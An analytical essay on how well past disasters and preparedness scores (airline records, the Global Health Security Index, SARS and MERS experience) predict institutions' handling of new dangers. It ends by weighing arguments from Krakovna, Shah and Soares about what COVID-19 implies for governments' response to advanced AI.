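*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses this model for catastrophes that could have prevented humans from existing. If P and Q are both 10%, survivors would estimate the risk at about 1.1%, roughly nine times too low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that we systematically underestimate the frequency of the worst asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars, because we estimate these risks from the Earth's past, which can't include a catastrophe that would have left nobody to study it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* similarly warns that nearly four billion years of life on Earth don't by themselves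 show that such events are rare.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we couldn't discover in our past a catastrophe that would have left no one to observe it, but denies that this biases our estimates the way survivorship does. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might agree. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but can still reasonably conclude that the marksmen probably missed on purpose.

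Whether to count our own survival as evidence of safety matters most for disasters that nobody would survive. Suppose a danger has either a 50% or a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, and we begin by thinking these equally likely. After ten safe centuries, people who count their survival as evidence should favour the lower risk by about 900 to 1. People who ignore it, because only survivors can ask the question, should still think the two equally likely. I think the firing squad example is a good reason to count survival. A prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the shooters missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death.

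For most institutions, it makes little difference that no one would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. An accidental nuclear war would probably leave some people alive who knew that it had happened. If such a war had a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leaving survivors, people alive afterward would put the risk at 47%, only slightly too low. Assessors should worry more about ordinary survivorship bias, such as judging roofing firms only by those still in business.

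### Why an airline's record is better evidence

Commercial airlines have made enough flights to prove that their accident rate is very low. Worldwide, they made about 40 million flights in 2024, with seven fatal accidents, or roughly one for every six million flights. By contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board doubted that launching a spacecraft would become as routine as air travel in the lifetime of anyone reading its report.

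Leaving aside small commuter planes, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. US airlines made well over 100 million flights in that time, so the rule of three puts the risk of such a crash below about 1 in 33 million per flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers claimed for the shuttle, there would have been more than 1,000 such crashes.

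An airline can't easily hide a crash, and the industry also collects reports of smaller mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report errors and near misses, and it has received more than two million reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations they report promptly. Airlines also study data recorded on routine flights, so they don't rely only on what people choose to report.

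Even this record could hide a local danger. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times in just over three years. These near misses were much better evidence about the danger at that airport than the national record was, though the record was strong evidence about the average flight.

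## Did past epidemics and preparedness scores predict how countries handled COVID-19?

People who score an institution's safeguards seldom find out whether they were right, because the disaster they had in mind usually doesn't happen. COVID-19 was an exception. In October 2019, three organisations published scores for how well 195 countries could cope with an epidemic, and within months the virus had reached nearly all of them.

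The organisations were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They called their scores the Global Health Security Index. Analysts used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country, according to *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, a paper by Rose, Paterra and colleagues, several of whom worked for those organisations. The questions fell into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which means general conditions such as political stability and infrastructure. The analysts combined the categories into an overall score from 0 to 100.

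The average country scored about 40. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) reports that the United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2. These scores mostly measured capacity, such as laboratories and emergency plans, rather than track record.

The index badly misjudged the United States, its top scorer, whose death rate from COVID-19 was more than 80 times Taiwan's. The index's makers ranked the United States first again in 2021, although Global Health NOW's *Dangerously Unprepared* (2021) said that even high-ranking countries had by then "failed dismally" in their response. But an index can misjudge one country and still rank the others well, so researchers compared scores with deaths across many countries.

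### Why the best-prepared countries first seemed to do worst

In the first comparisons, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to report worse COVID-19 outcomes. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between a country's score and its reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The positive correlation means that higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths. Goldschmidt lists six analyses from March to October 2020, all with results in the same direction.

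Laboratories and emergency plans are unlikely to have caused deaths. High-scoring countries probably differed from the rest in other ways that raised their death counts, most importantly in the age of their populations. COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have a larger share of them. When Haider and colleagues adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, the score no longer predicted deaths in either direction. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

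The researchers also tested whether countries with higher preparedness scores detected their first case sooner. The scores made little difference. Countries with more air passengers from China found cases earlier, and passenger numbers alone explained most of the variation in detection times once the researchers excluded one outlier, Nepal.

Reporting distorted the early results too. A country can only report the COVID-19 deaths that its doctors diagnose, so one with few tests and poor death records will appear to have had few deaths. One study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Injury rates similarly include only the injuries that are reported.

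The third distortion was timing. Goldschmidt compared scores with reported deaths in 20 European countries at four dates:

| Date | Correlation between score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The scores stayed the same throughout, but the virus reached some countries later than others. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in the group in July 2020 and four of the five highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended until somebody attacks in force. Vietnam, which many early commentators praised, had only a few cases a day until April 2021, but more than 13,000 a day by that September.

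Each of these correlations is imprecise because it covers only 20 countries. The 95% confidence interval for the July 2021 figure runs from about −0.80 to −0.14. Still, the correlation changed sign, so someone judging countries in the middle of the crisis could easily have drawn the wrong lesson.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view of the early results through a different analysis in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. They applied several statistical methods to data from 85 countries and attributed most of the puzzle to older populations, earlier outbreaks and misclassified deaths.

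Counting published studies is a poor way to settle the question, because studies that share the same early data aren't independent evidence. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Seven found more deaths in higher-scoring countries, three found fewer and three found no clear link (one study counts twice because its result changed over time).

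### Correcting for age and missing deaths

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both age and under-reporting in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times, because reported COVID-19 deaths depend on doctors identifying the virus. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as in the United States.

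To see why the second step matters, suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 15,000 excess deaths, and the reference death rates are 1% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Expected deaths | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Ratio | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The two countries lost the same share of their people, but the younger one did much worse for a population of its age.

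Before the age correction, the correlation between preparedness scores and excess deaths was 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths given their populations' ages. The link remained when Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income. The United States still did worse than its score predicted, and 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower ratios.

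This is the best result for the index, but it has three weaknesses. The most serious is that the result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link disappeared. Many poor countries don't keep full records of deaths, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. The finding therefore depends heavily on modelled deaths in the countries with the least data.

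The income-adjusted result is also uncertain, because it missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Ledesma and colleagues were testing 57 measures, so they set a strict threshold, a p-value of 0.0009. The overall score's p-value was 0.0015.

Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped develop the index. The article lists these affiliations but declares no competing interests. This is a reason to read it carefully but not to dismiss it, especially since the authors themselves published the test that their result failed.

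Another large study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), used IHME estimates for 177 countries and found no such link. It looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. Once it accounted for age, income, climate and other background conditions, preparedness scores predicted neither. Splitting deaths into two stages may have hidden a small benefit at each, but a strong effect should have been visible.

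### Islands

The scores also weren't clearly linked to deaths on islands. Across 145 non-island countries, the correlation between the score and age-adjusted excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 was −0.53. Across 49 islands it was −0.17, which could easily be chance.

Islands had slightly lower preparedness scores than other countries on average but far fewer deaths. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, put age-adjusted excess deaths at about 65 per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194 elsewhere. An island government can keep a virus out by closing its airports and ports, and may then never need its hospitals and contact tracers to deal with it. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other countries.

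The index gave no credit for this, and one of its indicators gave countries higher marks for not having restricted trade and travel because of disease. Rose and colleagues found that each extra point on that indicator was associated with 0.77 more excess deaths per 100,000 people in the first 100 days. The index's makers had followed the usual advice of the time, which discouraged border closures, so they marked countries down for a measure that turned out to help.

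Boyd and colleagues identified five places that openly tried to eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Together they had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. This probably overstates how well the strategy works, because a government that aims for zero cases but fails in the first month is likely to drop the aim and so be left off the list.

### Scores as a stand-in for wealth

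Rich countries can afford more laboratories and hospitals, so they get higher preparedness scores. They also have better housing, more accurate records and more money to support people who stay at home. High scores could therefore be associated with fewer deaths even if nothing they measure helped prevent deaths.

Goldschmidt's data fit this explanation. In the 20 European countries, the index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess deaths by July 2021, but income per person correlated about as strongly, at −0.71. The WHO's 2000 ranking of health systems was about as good as the new index at predicting the share of diagnosed patients who died.

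Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether preparedness scores predicted excess deaths in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoids most of the guesswork about missing deaths. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link weakened in both groups and was not statistically significant in most years.

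For example, suppose every rich country scores about 60 and has 5% more deaths than normal, while every poorer country scores about 45 and has 15% more. Across all these countries, the score would predict deaths very well, but no better than income alone would. It also wouldn't help predict which of two rich countries will do better.

Preparedness may still have helped, despite Jang and colleagues' results. They split 59 countries into two groups, which left fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each, so their test could have missed a modest benefit. Two categories, early detection and the risk environment, were still associated with fewer deaths in 2021 after adjustment for economic development. Wealth may also save lives partly by paying for preparedness, in which case comparing only countries of similar wealth hides some of the benefit of preparedness.

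In Ledesma and colleagues' results, the index's questions about epidemics predicted the death ratio less well than its questions about the country in general. A measure of general government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, much stronger than that of the index as a whole. The correlation was only −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.12 for practising those plans and −0.03 for running an emergency response, and the last two were not statistically significant.

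The index's makers say they never meant it as a forecast. Rose and colleagues call it an inventory of what a country has available, and compare it to checking a building's fire alarms. An inspector can't learn from the check whether people will leave when the alarm rings, but the alarm is still worth having. This is a fair argument for having the capacities the index lists, but a weaker defence of the ranking, since the main reason to compare countries' capacity is to learn which of them would cope.

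The United States had plenty of capacity that it failed to use, for reasons that a list of laboratories would not have predicted. Its states followed different policies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave mixed messages.

### Did experience predict better?

If preparedness scores were poor predictors, countries' experience with earlier epidemics might have been a better one. Like COVID-19, SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, mostly in East Asia, and MERS has caused repeated outbreaks since 2012, mostly in the Middle East.

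Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* that countries with more SARS cases in 2003 had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020. This held after they allowed for 20 other characteristics, including income, age, temperature and trust in government. Rose and colleagues also found fewer excess deaths in countries that had ever reported a SARS or MERS case. The benefit was clear for the first 300 days of a country's outbreak, but by day 500 it was too small to distinguish from chance. By then other countries had built up testing and tracing, and new variants were harder to contain.

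Chang and colleagues' result depends on very few countries, because at least three-quarters of their sample had no SARS cases. Their tests probably also overstate its statistical significance, because they average weekly estimates that largely repeat the same comparison.

A broader definition of experience gave the opposite result. In *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted a country as experienced if it had had SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, as 58% of their 80 countries had. The experienced countries had lost more years of life to COVID-19 by January 2021 than the others.

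This is the reference class problem again. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes, so a health ministry that fights it learns little about handling a virus that spreads through the air. Zika was also common in Latin America, which COVID-19 hit very hard. Poor data may also have distorted the results. The study counts Bolivia as a success, with only 7 years of life lost per 100,000 people, but Bollyky and colleagues estimate that more than 4 in every 1,000 Bolivians had died of COVID-19 by September 2021. Later waves are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

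### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's case shows more clearly how experience could help. In 2015, one traveller brought MERS to the country, where it spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government was slow to tell the public which hospitals were affected. Afterwards, the country changed its rules to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they used this power in February 2020. Chen and colleagues credit the lessons of SARS and MERS for South Korea's early use of widespread testing and contact tracing.

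South Korea handled COVID-19 better than its response to MERS alone would have suggested. Its failure with MERS led it to fix specific problems, and it faced a similar danger only five years later, before the reforms had time to lapse.

Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003 and built up its public health system afterwards. Boyd and colleagues report that this let Taiwan respond quickly to COVID-19 with early screening, quarantine and masks, and that it had few outbreaks in 2020 and 2021 and did not need lockdowns.

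People often cite both examples because they went well. Canada also had a serious SARS outbreak, which killed more than 40 people, but about 30,000 people there had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Taiwan. Japan did well by international standards, although Chen and colleagues class it as having no experience of the four diseases.

Saudi Arabia is harder to judge. After MERS it set up a command centre, a disease control agency and a national laboratory, according to *Cancer care during the COVID-19 pandemic*. By 1 June 2020 it had reported 87,000 cases of COVID-19 but only 525 deaths. The same article suggests that the country's young population may explain the low number of deaths.

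South Korea and Taiwan share several other advantages. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea is nearly one, since almost nobody crosses its only land border. Both are rich, and many people in both already wore masks when ill. Chang and colleagues controlled for trust in government, and Rose and colleagues for being an island, but neither study controlled for region. So few countries had large SARS or MERS outbreaks that no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of experience from the effect of being in East Asia.

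Trust is a rival explanation for how countries fared. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and each other. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections. But the evidence on trust is also mixed. *Covid-19*, an article on whether high-trust societies fared better, describes a study in which infections peaked sooner in countries that scored high on some measures of trust, perhaps because people who trust each other meet more freely.

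### What countries changed after Ebola

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 allows a wider test, because even many governments without cases changed their plans in response. For *Systems analysis of the effects of the 2014-16 Ebola crisis*, Hanson-DeFusco, Shi and colleagues (2023) searched 803 documents for evidence of such changes. Ten of the 11 countries with Ebola cases reused their Ebola policies against COVID-19, and 164 of 234 other countries and territories had adapted their health systems.

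The countries that had made changes tended to respond to COVID-19 earlier and more strictly, but their reported cases and deaths in 2020 did not differ significantly from those of countries that had not. Under-reporting could have hidden a benefit, particularly in poorer countries. The 11 countries with Ebola cases also ranged from Liberia, where Ebola killed thousands, to Italy and the United Kingdom, which had only a few patients. The documents may show little more than that a ministry rewrote its plan or sent staff on a course, which is weak evidence that it had become better at stopping an epidemic.

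### How much carried over to the new danger

Even the index's most favourable worldwide result, taken at face value, supports only modest forecasts. With a correlation of −0.39, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries would have had the lower death ratio about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For general government effectiveness, which had a correlation of −0.60, the figure is about 70%. Both percentages are approximate because they assume that scores and deaths follow a bell curve. Most of the advantage over chance comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones. For two countries of similar wealth, the score would probably predict little better than a random guess.

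Experience with earlier epidemics seems to have helped when a country had built something that also worked against COVID-19, such as South Korea's emergency approval of tests. But even closely related diseases differ in ways that limit how much earlier experience helps. People with SARS were most infectious once they were seriously ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, but people with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms. If the benefit of experience with SARS and MERS faded within 500 days, we should expect experience with epidemics to help less with AI, which differs from COVID-19 much more than COVID-19 did from SARS.

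The pandemic is also closer to a single test than to 200 tests of whether performance in familiar epidemics carries over to new ones. Nearly 200 countries faced COVID-19, but they all faced the same virus in the same years. The same countries might have ranked very differently against a virus that mainly killed children, or one that spread through water.

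## Does the response to COVID-19 show how governments would handle advanced AI?

Experience with SARS helped some countries respond to COVID-19, but the benefit faded within two years. Some AI researchers have still used the pandemic to forecast how governments would handle advanced AI. They rely more on mistakes that most governments made than on the differences between countries.

### Krakovna's argument and Shah's replies

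Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, considered a future in which AI becomes powerful over years rather than suddenly. Under a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people think this would be safer, because governments could learn from weaker systems, act on warnings and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them:

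- **Experience.** Governments had dealt with SARS, but what they learned did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Lessons from weaker AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones either.
- **Warnings.** Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western countries then had at least a month while the virus spread in China, and most of them did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing.
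- **Agreement.** As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted early action risked looking panicky, and Krakovna expected the same for AI.

Krakovna concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improve.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison held. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every few days, but Shah expected governments to have years to make the important decisions about AI. But AI might never produce a crisis that forces a quick decision.

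Shah also thought that the pandemic had raised more new problems than AI would. For example, every country needed masks at once, so nobody could buy them from a country without an epidemic. But Shah expected the reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals to stay much the same as the systems improve, so people could study them early. Shah partly withdrew this objection after another commenter pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar tasks.

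Shah's last objection was that AI safety researchers hope to learn from weak systems and avoid building dangerous ones, whereas governments in 2020 were trying to contain a virus that already existed. Krakovna answered that governments can also prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Krakovna also suggested that the hurried response of 2020 was the right comparison for AI that becomes dangerous within months, but that for slow takeoff the better comparison was how well governments had prepared before 2020.

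Governments had years to prepare for a pandemic before 2020 and still prepared badly, which strengthens Krakovna's argument. Most then took about two months to act in 2020, even though an epidemic was already visible in China. Shah's argument depends on governments acting years ahead, without deaths to prompt them, and the pandemic is discouraging evidence about whether they would.

In a later comment, Krakovna reported that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Britain, however, had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant, partly to avoid "cancelling" Christmas. If practice with similar warnings helps, small AI accidents might teach governments to handle larger ones.

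The pandemic can also support a milder forecast. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* treats COVID-19 as typical of how people handle crises and predicts a middling result for AI, with partial solutions and a lot of misinformation. A commenter replied that this is reassuring only if humanity survives the middling result. Humanity's survival was never in doubt during COVID-19, so the pandemic can't show whether we would survive a similar result with AI.

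### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used the pandemic as a more specific test. In early 2021 Soares had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to improve governments' handling of biological risks as practice for AI. By 2022 Soares thought the practice run had failed. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

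1. After a pandemic, it is much easier to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous than to restrict AI.
2. Governments did not manage even that.
3. So a warning from AI, such as a serious accident, would not bring an adequate response.

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. The ferret flu experiments are an example.

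Soares had good reasons to think that research on dangerous viruses would be easier to restrict than AI. Governments fund much of this research, so they can restrict it by withholding money, and few people would be worse off if they did. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract than the case for fearing a virus.

COVID-19 was an ambiguous warning about laboratories because nobody has established that the virus came from one. If it came from an animal market, the pandemic mainly showed the danger of those markets. Chatham House observes that the dispute over the virus's origins fed political division and made it harder to respond better in the future. A proven laboratory leak would have been a fairer test of whether governments restrict dangerous research after a disaster.

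AI may also be easier to control in one respect, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, while thousands of laboratories can work with pathogens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, accepted that scarce materials had helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but pointed out that a bigger bomb doesn't make its owner richer. A more powerful AI system probably would, and nobody knows in advance how powerful a system can be before it becomes too dangerous.

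The second premise was broadly true in 2022. The US government had lifted its pause on funding for some of this research in 2017 and still had no ban, and no global ban was in prospect.

### Does failure at an easy task predict failure at a hard one?

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Critics replied that governments can be good at one task and still be bad at an easier one.

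Suppose half of all governments can manage an easier task and a fifth can manage a harder one. If both tasks depend on the same ability, a government that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one. If they depend on unrelated abilities, its chance of managing the harder one is still 20%. Someone who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should lower their forecast for that government from 20% to 10%. This is a large change, but it doesn't prove that the government will fail the harder task, and its size depends on how alike the two tasks are.

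The US government was slow to provide COVID-19 tests, which many other countries managed quickly. Yet it also committed billions of dollars to vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and regulators authorised the first within a year of the virus's discovery. Developing a vaccine that fast was much harder than making a test. But this success gives only modest grounds for hope about AI, because restricting AI would mean stopping companies from doing something they want to do, rather than paying them to do it.

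Critics also objected that COVID-19 is just one case. Krakovna and Soares list many failures, but many failures in a single crisis may be little better evidence than one failure.

The campaigns Soares judged were also few and had not been running long. One of the main US efforts sought $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in President Biden's Build Back Better bill, but Congress dropped the funding. A commenter who knew the campaign thought its supporters had enough contacts to get the money proposed but too little power to protect it from rival demands. Another wrote that activists normally expect a major law to take six to ten years, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign behind a US law on drug prices. A British commenter had found it fairly easy to influence pandemic policy.

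Soares had anticipated part of this objection, that sympathetic advisers might be more senior and get more done in 20 years, but doubted that good advisers have much effect. We can't tell from the 2022 evidence who was right, because one or two years of lobbying is a poor test of what ten years would achieve.

A defender of Soares replied differently, arguing that past successes are not enough because controlling advanced AI may be harder than anything governments have ever managed. Before relying on governments, the defender argued, we should want evidence that outsiders can make at least one of them perform better than any government ever has. COVID-19 was a chance for outsiders to do this and they didn't, so Soares would place more hope in companies.

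This reply is hard to refute, but it makes the pandemic much less important to the argument. Someone who believes AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved should be pessimistic even if governments had handled COVID-19 well. Someone who thinks a few moderate rules would be enough can accept every criticism of the pandemic response and remain hopeful. They mainly disagree about how hard AI is to manage, and the pandemic provides little evidence about that.

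### What governments have managed before

Soares's critics named several dangers that governments did handle, the simplest being the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these programs, and in 1998 the US Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about the problem. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, so part of the work was probably unnecessary.

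Organisations knew the deadline for fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, and most could protect themselves by repairing their own systems. A bank that did nothing risked losing track of its own accounts. An AI developer that takes too little care may impose most of the harm on other people, and nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a closer match because it restricted a profitable industry worldwide. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments agreed to the treaty two years later. It first required them to halve CFC production, and later amendments required a full phase-out. The treaty also restricted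 trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to comply. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made the treaty to limit them much easier to achieve. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the replacements, and most consumers hardly noticed the change. Even with these advantages, the treaty took 13 years from the first warning. No comparable substitute exists for a more capable AI system, unless developers can make safer systems that are just as useful.

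Members extended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement gases that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Chatham House notes that a US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. It argues that crises mostly lead governments to use existing plans rather than create new ones. South Korea's emergency approval of COVID-19 tests fits this pattern, since the country had changed its rules after MERS.

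The third success began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing with nuclear weapons in four of its republics. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle them. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. The programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. It worked because the governments holding the weapons wanted the money and help, at least for a time. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013. The programme is an encouraging example of cooperation between former enemies, but it disposed of old weapons that had become a burden, whereas AI developers would have to give up something they still want.

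NASA's success in tracking asteroids has depended on how hard the task was and how much money Congress provided. A comet struck Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, a goal it reached slightly late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half. Neither task required NASA to stop other people from doing anything.

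| Danger | Who had to act or give something up | What made action easier |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Owners of faulty computer systems | A fixed date, and owners who would suffer from their own failures |
| Ozone loss | Makers and users of CFCs | Measured damage and affordable substitutes |
| Soviet weapons | Former Soviet states, with US money | Governments that wanted help |
| Large asteroids | NASA | A low cost and no opponents |
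| Advanced AI | Companies and countries competing to build it | Few chip suppliers, but no agreed deadline or substitute |

Governments may also respond better to a risk that harms decision-makers. President Reagan, whose government helped negotiate the ozone treaty, had had skin cancer removed, though nobody can show that this affected US policy. COVID-19 put both Boris Johnson and Donald Trump in hospital, so personal danger is not enough to ensure a good response. A commenter suggested that AI could frighten governments more than the virus did, because it might threaten the state's power. That fear could lead a government to restrict AI or to build it first.

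Critics chose these cases because they were successes. A pessimist could cite climate change and antibiotic resistance, where governments have made much less progress despite decades of warning. Neither list shows how often governments succeed. The lists are more useful for identifying what the successful cases had in common, and AI lacks most of those features.

The response to recombinant DNA may be a better precedent than the response to COVID-19, because scientists and officials restricted the technology before anyone was hurt. Issues in Science and Technology describes how leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to propose safeguards. Most of these became official guidelines for US-funded research in June 1976. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, which made agreement easier.

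In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. When fission papers later began to disappear from a leading US journal, Soviet physicists took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed Moscow to act. AI developers today also have rivals, so one country's restraint could similarly prompt another to act.

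### Pathogen research after 2022

A commenter on Soares's essay asked whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change the forecast. The restrictions took nearly four years to arrive, and they apply to only one country.

In May 2024 the White House expanded the list of experiments that needed special review, although the new rules were narrower than an earlier proposal (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, whose estimates of laboratory risk had started the dispute with Fouchier, gave the new rules an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024).

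Those rules never took effect. President Trump signed an order to replace them on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

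Meanwhile, in a notice to scientists, NIH (2025) had already ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and begun suspending other projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases, counted more than 40 suspended awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, and many were basic studies of the bacterium. The government had moved quickly, but it may have stopped useful work along with dangerous work.

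The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making a pathogen spread more easily, letting it infect new species and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

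The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research bans only federal funding for it, though NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on such research. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would take new laws. It only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules, and warns that ignoring them could hurt later applications.

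Scientists also disagree about how the policy will work. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definitions could obstruct research on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, thought the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", the Society of Environmental Journalists reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Much depended on detailed guidance, which agencies had until mid-November to write.

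This weakens Soares's second premise without overturning it. A forecast that governments would do nothing would have been wrong. But the largest restriction came six and a half years after the pandemic began, covers only federal funding, and depends on a policy that a later president could replace as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. And Soares was asking for coordination between countries, which one country's funding rules can't provide.

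### The pandemic agreement

Countries have made some progress together. In May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research, and it can't enter into force until countries finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that result from them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a virus, they will get some of the vaccines.

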